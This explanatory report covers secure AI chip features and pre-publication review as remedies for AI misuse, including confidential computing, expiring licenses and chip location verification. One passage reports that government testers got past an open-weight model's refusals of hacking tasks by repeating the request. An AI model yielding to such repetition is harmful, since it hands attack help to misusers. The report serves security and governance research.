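# Secure AI Chips and Pre-Publication Review as Remedies for AI Misuse, and the Debate over Release Norms

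## AI misuse and the two remedies proposed in 2018

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems or research to cause harm. Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and AI companies report that state-linked groups use it to help with cyberattacks, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed two remedies as questions for research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. One was to build security features into the chips that run AI, and the other was to check AI research for security risks before it is published. Many of the points they raised are still central to the debate over what AI developers should release.

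The term misuse does not cover accidents. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, also exclude incompetent use, and they admit that what counts as misuse is still contentious because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. For example, they count a government's use of facial recognition to track a minority as misuse, though the government would say it is keeping order.

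AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Brundage and colleagues compare it to human intelligence in this respect. A program that looks for software flaws is useful both to companies that want to fix them and to intruders who want to exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels needs few changes to deliver explosives. Any measure that denies the technology to misusers will therefore also deny it to some legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

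### Models, weights and computing power

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In training, the developer feeds the model an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected material to improve particular skills or make it decline harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, but a single user needs only a small fraction of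 the computing power used in training.

All this money pays for the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model, copy it and train it further. Developers of open-weight models let the public download that file. Developers of closed models keep it on their own servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Access varies within both groups, and Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels, from a model that no outsider can access to one whose weights, data and code anyone may use for any purpose. Most models that people call open source fall short of the most open level because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

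A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block answers, ban users and withdraw the model if necessary. Developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking exercises, AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by repeating the request a few times. But open weights also let researchers and small firms study and adapt models that they could never afford to train, and withholding the weights denies them that benefit.

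### What a misuser needs

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the harm reaches its victims, and others respond. Chip security and publication review both act at the start of this chain. To have an AI capability, a person needs knowledge of the methods, a trained model, computing power and enough skill to put them together. Training a model from scratch also takes data. Someone who obtains the weights of a trained model can do without much of this, because the data and most of the computation were already used to train it. Some harms also require means outside AI. For example, someone with a design for a new toxin must still obtain the ingredients and make it before it can hurt anyone.

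| What a misuser needs | Where it comes from | What chip security features could do | What limits on publication could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of methods | Papers, published code | Nothing | Delay or withhold the most dangerous details |
| A trained model | Downloaded or stolen weights, or the misuser's own training | Make weights hard to copy off a chip | Keep weights private and offer the model as a service |
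| Computing power | Owned or rented chips | Restrict who uses a chip and record what it did | Nothing directly |
| Skill | Study, experience, hired help | Nothing | Leave more for the misuser to work out |
| Means outside AI | Suppliers of chemicals, drones, online accounts | Nothing | Nothing |

Brundage and colleagues noted that attackers may find powerful hardware costly to obtain, whereas software and scientific findings spread easily, and other people reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. This difference explains why the two remedies were paired. Review has to happen before publication, but governments can still act on chips long after the knowledge is out, because chips are physical goods. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a group of researchers add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. They see three uses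 for it: monitoring who develops AI, steering resources towards beneficial projects, and enforcing rules. They disagree widely about which of the resulting policies would be desirable.

Knowledge is harder to target, and Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on algorithmic insights to be blunt. They would limit capabilities only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

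### The 2018 report

The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions, including the AI company OpenAI, research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They considered only deliberate attacks using technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Much of their worry was that automation would make skilled attacks possible with little human labor. One example they return to is spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than mass phishing but takes skilled labor, and AI could do the research and writing for many victims at once.

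Brundage and colleagues made mild formal recommendations. They asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take dual use seriously. They also wanted the field to borrow good practice from areas such as computer security and to bring more kinds of expert into the discussion. They listed secure chips and restricted publication separately, as topics for further study. They wanted to draw attention to such measures without making specific proposals that might prove unviable, and they acknowledged many disagreements among themselves. Press coverage soon presented these topics as advice. In a TechTarget interview with Rob Clyde, vice chairman of the IT governance association ISACA, the interviewer spoke of a "recommendation" to delay publication until someone had vetted the results.

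The 2018 paper considered whether designers could add features to AI chips that prevent copying, restrict access or allow audits of what a chip has done. It described the timing as favorable because AI was moving to specialized processors, which looked far more feasible to secure than computers in general. Its boldest idea was a chip from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original. A model would then resemble a physical object, and an authority could tightly control the number of dangerous systems. The paper also discussed the tamper-proof chips used in cryptography, which show signs of interference and have layouts that are hard for outsiders to decipher. An AI developer might make a promise credible by building certain rules into such a chip, so that it stops working if anyone tampers with them.

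Brundage and colleagues listed substantial obstacles to secure AI chips. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and they knew of none made for AI. Manufacturers could undermine the hardware, and whoever controls a supply chain might plant weaknesses to spy or sabotage. With vendors in many countries, it was unclear who would ensure compliance. A related idea was to survey the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile material, but this might encourage a wasteful race to own the most.

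Clyde liked the idea of secure chips because he thought a safeguard is harder to break the lower it sits in the system. He expected them to add cost and complexity, and thought some existing AI software would need changes to run on them. According to TechTarget, he also objected that copy prevention would not stop a misuser from training another model where the code is open, and that this model might be worse but still good enough. Few misusers could now afford to train a leading model, but they have less need to, because developers give away models that trail the leaders by months.

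Brundage and colleagues began with the benefits of publishing openly, which lets researchers build on one another's work and apply results quickly in many areas. They then asked whether some findings should be published late, in part or not at all. Their pre-publication risk assessment meant working out what would happen if a particular capability became widely available, then deciding whether and how fully to publish. Research on hacking was an obvious candidate. Software that imitates a particular person's voice was another, because it could be used for both fraud and disinformation, though even there they saw a case for openness, because security testers might learn from it.

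A figure in the report illustrates what partial publication can achieve. It ranges from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program that leaves out the working details), to source code with trained models and tutorials. Each step lowers the skill needed to reproduce the result. An imitator who has only the description knows the result is possible but must still find the method. With pseudocode, the imitator has the method but must still do the engineering, and with the full release, the imitator can follow instructions. Researchers were already choosing options in between, for instance by publishing code without the settings that make it work well.

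The figure is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, and Brundage and colleagues suspected that openness has more than one dimension. Open-weight models support that suspicion. A reader with a complete paper and all its code still needs chips to train the model, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't need to train it or understand how it was made. A developer can therefore publish almost nothing about its methods and still release the capability.

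Two other proposals would have put conditions on access. Under selective sharing, researchers would share hazardous results only with organizations that met criteria such as sound information security, perhaps with random inspections by other members of the group. Central access licensing, an early form of what later writers call structured access, would let customers use a capability through a provider's data centers without receiving the code, much as they use closed models today. The provider could limit the speed of use to hamper mass phishing and take legal action against customers who broke its terms.

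Central access drew the most serious doubts. It concentrates AI in a few organizations, and those organizations or their insiders could misuse it. Some workshop participants considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. An outsider might also reconstruct a model by sending it enough queries. More generally, Brundage and colleagues warned against using security as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial, and they asked those who adopt new restrictions to state their reasons publicly. OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the report, listed pre-publication assessment and selective sharing as potential solutions in its own statement on the report.

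The authors also did not expect secrecy to hold against everyone. Some researchers would not comply, and well-resourced attackers could turn to espionage, so secrecy would mainly help against less capable misusers. Clyde, who was more skeptical about how long secrecy could last, told TechTarget that he could accept a delay of one to three months for research that exposes vulnerabilities. He thought that after that the results would leak, and perhaps not to the people who needed them for protection.

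### Once weights are public

Before a developer releases weights, chip security and publication review support each other. Keeping a model private does little good if someone steals the weights, and copy prevention is meant to stop such theft. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

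After release, preventing copying no longer helps, and reviewers cannot reverse the decision. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find the file elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats prevention alone as insufficient once weights are public. Society can still strengthen its defenses and control the other things a misuser needs, such as dangerous chemicals. Within AI itself, the chips needed to run the model are one of the few control points left.

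Withholding a model helps only for a limited time, because open-weight developers are close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider in hacking ability. AISI measured it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven months in October 2026. A company that keeps its model closed therefore gives defenders perhaps three to seven months before similar abilities are free to download.

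Whether secure chips could still limit misuse after that depends on how large an operation the misuser plans. Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of hardware. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A state or criminal group that wanted to run thousands of copies would need hardware on a similar scale, and chips that restricted or recorded their own use could hinder it.

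A lone attacker needs far less. AISI estimated that one long run at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled at around the eleventh of 32 steps, but cost was hardly the reason. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to the tests. Security features limited to data-center chips would not apply to such a GPU.

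## Security features built into AI chips

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells some of the protections that Brundage and colleagues asked about in 2018. Since the H100 data-center GPU, its chips have offered confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the owner of the machine while the chip is working on them. Companies can therefore run sensitive work on rented hardware. Most proposals to govern AI through chips, such as licenses that expire or meters that count computation, would use the same underlying technology, but few have got past the design stage.

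### From a secret key to a signed report

The first building block is a unique secret key, which NVIDIA burns into tiny fuses on each H100 during manufacture. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read it, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they worked out much of the system by intercepting messages between its components. The security processor signs messages with a second key derived from the first, and anyone can check the signatures against NVIDIA's public certificates. Engineers call this a root of trust because every later check depends on it. It is secure only if the manufacturer kept the key secret and nobody can read it out of the silicon.

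Secure boot checks a GPU's firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, before letting it run. NVIDIA signs its firmware, and a processor on the chip checks the signature when the GPU starts. Red Hat (2026) explains that this happens before the operating system can communicate with the GPU, so even the machine's owner cannot load an altered version. An owner might still reinstall an old signed version that has a known flaw. The usual defense, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), is to store a minimum version number in secure memory and reject anything older. Petrie and Aarne also describe how an attacker with physical access to the chip can disturb its voltage during the signature check so that a forged file passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

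Attestation gives a remote customer evidence of what software a chip started with. The chip computes digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signs them and sends them in a report to the customer, who compares them with known good values. A match shows that a genuine chip started with the expected software, but that software may still contain flaws, and the report does not show what the chip's users intend to do.

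The trusted execution environment then protects the computation itself. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data to compute with it. Intel's version for CPUs, called TDX, runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host system never has. NVIDIA's GPUs leave their memory unencrypted and block outside access to it with a hardware firewall. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. These protections depend on both designs being sound, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the CPU versions. They also depend on nobody opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, an attack that NVIDIA leaves out of its threat model. The host can also still switch the machine off.

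### Enclosures against tampering

Confidential computing mostly protects a cloud customer's data from the provider that runs the hardware. In many governance proposals, the adversary is instead the chip's owner, who may have unsupervised physical access to it for months, so these proposals add a physical enclosure.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of protective enclosure for chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks after someone has interfered with it, which helps only if an inspector checks it. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases the chip's secrets or destroys the chip. It needs sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires in the wall whose electrical resistance changes when someone drills through, and usually a battery in case the owner cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy a chip, including capacitors that overload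 its circuits and a thin layer of nanothermite that burns them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests removing the need for a battery by deriving the chip's encryption key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Damage to the wall changes these measurements, so the key can no longer be derived.

Such enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US certification scheme, all from IBM or Private Machines. AI chips are harder to enclose because coolant and fast data cables have to pass through the wall. NVIDIA's B200, for example, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to make AI data centers tamper-evident would take two to ten person-years. They give no such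 estimate for an enclosure that could withstand a determined state.

### Sending weights to a rented chip

Suppose an AI company wants to run its private model on a GPU in someone else's data center. It encrypts the weights on its own premises, uploads the file and keeps the decryption key. The data center's staff can copy the file but cannot use it. The company then starts a confidential virtual machine on the rented server, and the GPU checks its firmware as it boots in confidential mode. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys that protect everything sent between them.

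Before the company sends the decryption key, it requests a signed report from the CPU on the virtual machine and one from the GPU on itself. If the company uses Intel's verification service, Intel checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's service and returns a single signed token that covers both. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA advises customers to proceed only if the report is valid and correct. If someone has altered the software that the virtual machine loaded, the software's fingerprint will not match the expected one and the company will withhold the key.

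If everything matches, the company sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them behind its firewall, so the data center can host the model without its staff being able to read the weights.

The company still has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and its own programmers. Attestation would not detect a badly written program that sends the weights to an outside address, because the company approved that program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, therefore also recommends tight limits on what can leave the protected environment.

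### What confidential computing costs

The best measurements come from two companies in the confidential computing business, which have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that, with confidential computing turned on, the GPU in NVIDIA's B300 ran calculations at 99.8 percent of normal speed, but a server answering users' requests with a language model lost 13 to 27 percent of its throughput. They traced the loss to encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU, which run one at a time. Software for running language models makes many small copies and is designed to save time by overlapping them, which these transfers prevent. Changing one setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one common type of workload. A new loading program cut the loading time for a large open-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Most of these figures come from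 single runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that serving models on the B200 loses only 1 to 3 percent of performance with well-configured software, but could lose 30 to 40 percent with unmodified software. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent, because chips exchange far more data with one another in training and have to encrypt all of it. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection is secure. Both teams found that moving data causes the slowdown, which engineers can reduce with better software. A cloud company that serves models could probably accept a 1 to 3 percent loss, but the developer of a leading model might object to losing a tenth of its training capacity.

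Scale used to be the main limitation of confidential computing on GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still reported that it did not work across several chips, but the Blackwell measurements show that it does. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. Training a leading model takes hundreds of such racks or more, and neither team measured traffic between servers.

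Attestation has also fallen behind the hardware. Yin and Wang note that on the B300, a customer can verify the GPUs but not the software that routes data among them. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, NVIDIA said that verifying dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system was still a challenge.

### Locking weights to chosen chips

Ansari's paper is the broadest recent review of what governments could require of AI hardware. It rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, needing only engineering, needing research and development, or speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. Most of the deployable mechanisms are administrative, such as export controls and cloud companies' billing records. The mechanisms that rival states would need to check on each other are mostly still research projects.

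The exception is weight protection, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers achievable on current hardware, without chips made specially for governance. But the copy-proof chip that Brundage and colleagues imagined would do more than today's products. Confidential computing shields a model from the machine's owner, though the developer who holds the key can still copy it without limit.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose something closer to the 2018 idea. A chip would encrypt a model's weights before they left it, so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. A developer could then have a foreign data center run its model, and the operator could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. No AI chip on sale enforces such a restriction.

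A developer that wants better protection than the market offers has to ask early, because chipmakers must include security features before they send a finished design to the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against attackers as capable as states, tells developers to write features such as attestation and tamper protection into their purchase contracts.

### Licenses that expire

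A chip with a license requirement would work only while its license was current. Petrie and colleagues explain that licenses have to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any shutdown signal. The chip can therefore be shut off dependably only if it stops working when no new license arrives.

The most detailed design that Ansari reviews, by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. Because each number is new, nobody can reuse an old license. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the logic it controls and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand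 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks have no enclosure of their own, but an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them.

The think tank RAND outlined a milder version, in which a GPU without a valid license drops to 1 percent of its performance. RAND likened it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be able to add a license check to existing chips, but only with the chipmaker's help, since secure boot rejects firmware that the chipmaker has not signed.

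No AI chip has such a license requirement today, and Ansari judges that hardware off-switches still need research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that four nonetheless included kill-switches and three included licenses that work without an internet connection.

### Limits on linking chips

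Five of the same eight proposals would restrict the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange huge volumes of corrections to the model's weights, while a chip answering a question only has to send out some text. A low-bandwidth connection to the outside world would therefore slow training badly but hardly affect ordinary use.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. They believe inspectors with physical access to the site could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing the owner's code. A version built into the chips would restrict fast connections to an approved group. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a US government request for comment, would allow less than 1 gigabyte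 per second outside the group, compared with the up to 900 gigabytes per second that links between H100s carry.

Ansari rates external limits as near-term and limits inside the chip as speculative. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop a leading training run without hindering legitimate scientific computing. A limit that works against today's training methods may also not work for long, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

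### Metering computation

A meter would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use this count as a rough measure of the model's capabilities. The H100 already has counters that record operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and engineers use them to find faults and improve performance. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a meter but also the easiest to cheat, because software can access them through the firmware.

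Counting operations across thousands of chips is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. In their design, each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed to its data. It attaches this log to whatever it sends, and the receiver keeps the higher figure for each entry. For a cluster of a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with normal traffic.

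A developer might also stop a run just below the limit, then feed the partly trained model back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring either an audit of incoming data or a long delay. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer that wanted to use ten times that much computation would need at least 30 months.

Signed records of training may arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using existing trusted execution environments to document which code and data went into a model. A developer can use such a record to support its claims about that model, but it can still train another model on the same chips without recording it.

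### FlexHEG and its guarantee processor

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine most of these functions in one device. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the 2025 reports on it. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a much simpler "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world. Its design would be open for anyone to inspect.

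The guarantee processor would have access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip and to part of the chip's internal state. It could repeat a small random sample of the chip's calculations to check that the operator had described them truthfully. Its reports can be very limited, such as a signed statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Petrie and Aarne think the most practical place for it is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center, because operators can replace that card without redesigning the GPU. However, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory, so NVIDIA might have to change that feature first.

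The proposal deliberately leaves open who sets the rules. In the mildest arrangement, there are no rules, and owners use the device only to prove things about their own work. An owner could also commit irrevocably to a rule for a fixed period. At the other extreme, a group of states would write rules for everyone, and the chip would block any work that broke them.

The chip would accept an update to its rules only if enough designated parties, say five out of seven, had signed it, and it could require more signatures for a complete overhaul than for a small adjustment. To keep owners from ignoring unwelcome updates, the chip could stop working after perhaps three months without one. Petrie and colleagues also discuss permanent basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights, that would prevent whoever controls the updates from shutting a chip down completely. However, nobody could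 reliably fix a mistake in permissions designed never to change.

A prototype monitors a chip's power use, but the complete device remains a design. Petrie and Aarne suggest an outside development program costing $10 million to $100 million. They aim to add no more than 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a data center, and estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of its computing power. They expect deployment within two to four years if the parts fit existing servers easily. Building the parts into the chips would be more secure but slower. Designers need one to four years, and the older chips then take about three or four more to become obsolete for leading-edge work. A manufacturer that began today would finish between 2030 and 2034.

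### Which misuse a chip could stop

| Function | State in December 2026 | Cost | Misuse it could hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale | 1–3% of throughput when serving models with well-configured software, up to 40% without; 10–13% in training | Theft of weights |
| Weights locked to chosen chips | Design | Not measured | Theft of weights, removal of safeguards |
| Expiring licenses | Design | Under 1% of the chip's transistors (estimate) | Large unauthorized training runs |
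| Limits on linking chips | Design; external version feasible soon | Not measured | Large unauthorized training runs |
| Metering | Counters on sale; secure meter is a design | Not measured | Large unauthorized training runs |
| Guarantee processor | Design; prototype of power monitoring | 1–2% of data-center cost (target) | Theft of weights, large unauthorized training runs |

Existing chip features offer some protection against theft. An insider at a data center who copies an encrypted file cannot use it without the key, but a thief who breaks into the developer's own systems may find both the file and the key.

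Large unauthorized training runs are a plausible target too, because they need so many chips, but almost every tool for stopping them is still only a proposal. These tools would also work only on chips with the new features. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could keep control of known facilities even if dangerous models came to need much less computing power. The search for hidden facilities would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Tracking chips from the factory and checking their locations both help find hidden facilities.

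Harmful requests to a small model are the hardest misuse for a chip to detect. A chip multiplies large tables of numbers whether the model is writing a phishing email or a real message from a colleague. Software can often distinguish training from other work by its power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Harmful and harmless requests to the same model do not differ in this way. Petrie and colleagues note that even a search for software flaws looks the same on the chip whatever the user intends. They gave up the original idea for FlexHEG, a device that would enforce its rules by itself and report to no one, partly because a chip cannot measure malicious intent.

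A filter that reads the request has a better chance, and a guarantee processor could refuse to run a model unless its filter was switched on. This would help with models that have never left protected chips, but not with open-weight models on gaming GPUs. Petrie and colleagues accept that people who need only a little computing power will almost always find some that no rule covers. Confidential computing may make matters slightly worse, because it stops cloud companies from reading their customers' data, including harmful requests.

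## Verifying where a chip is

Location verification, which checks that a chip is where its buyer said it would be, is the chip security feature closest to becoming a legal requirement. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual US defense bill, which would require companies to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The requirement targets smugglers who take restricted AI chips to China. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message and calculates the farthest away it could be. It can use the signing keys that NVIDIA's chips already contain.

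### How chips go missing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed only a little over ten smuggling schemes. Those schemes set a minimum, and researchers have to guess how many others there were. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, said it matters a lot whether 50 or 90 percent of the trade is hidden. The true total would be twice the known total if 50 percent is hidden, and ten times if 90 percent is.

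The long supply chain makes AI chips easier to smuggle. Most chips that US companies sell abroad are made abroad and never pass through the United States. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes sales to shell companies in countries outside the export controls, and a case in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asia.

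NVIDIA used to play down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of its Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

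The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, looks for chip smuggling using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional visits to buyers. These methods have led to indictments, but BIS has no routine way to locate a chip once the first buyer no longer has it.

### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It uses landmark servers, which are computers at known locations. A single check has four steps:

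1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered. Because the number is new, the owner cannot have recorded the answer in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and converts it into a maximum distance.

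The conversion is simple. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Suppose the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, or 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fiber, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer for a regulator because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which is faster than fiber. The chip is usually much closer than either limit because cable detours, routers and the signing itself all add time.

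Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore, where the buyer claimed the chip would be. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be anywhere in mainland China. It could still be in Jakarta or Bangkok. If a server in Jakarta then gets a response within 12 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 1,800 km of Jakarta, which rules out Bangkok, about 2,300 km away. Each response places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A nearby server narrows the area most, since a response within 1 millisecond would put the chip no more than 150 km away.

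The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. A delay makes the circle larger, so the chip may seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there, and any extra delay weakens its owner's claim that it is in Singapore. The owner could set up a relay computer in Singapore, but without the chip's key, the relay would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

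Ordinary network congestion also delays answers from chips that have not moved, so a slow answer leaves a chip's location unconfirmed but does not prove that someone has moved it. The operator can repeat the check many times and keep the fastest result, because a single fast answer is enough to establish the maximum distance to the chip.

Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. The original proposal for AI chips, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), accepted the loss of precision for this reason. Export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in, and a limit of a few hundred kilometers is often enough to determine the country. It is less useful near a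 border. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, for example, are next to each other, and a tenth of a millisecond of unexplained delay corresponds to about 10 km of fiber.

### Identifying a chip without a key

The signature in step 2 matters as much as the timing. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could load it into a decoy, leave the decoy in the approved data center and ship the real chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by its physical irregularities instead. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and the differences slightly affect the timing of their calculations.

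Their test makes the parts of a GPU race one another. The NVIDIA H200 they used contains many small processors that work in parallel. In each round, one task on every processor tries to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The number each processor reads depends on when it reaches the counter, and the order varies from one GPU to another. The program runs many rounds and joins the results into a fingerprint.

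If the fingerprint never changed, the owner could record it once and replay it after moving the chip. Tee and Happel therefore start the race from a seed, a number that determines which tasks take part and how long each one waits. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many secret seeds and record the results. A landmark server would later send one of these seeds, compare the chip's answer with the record and time the reply as before.

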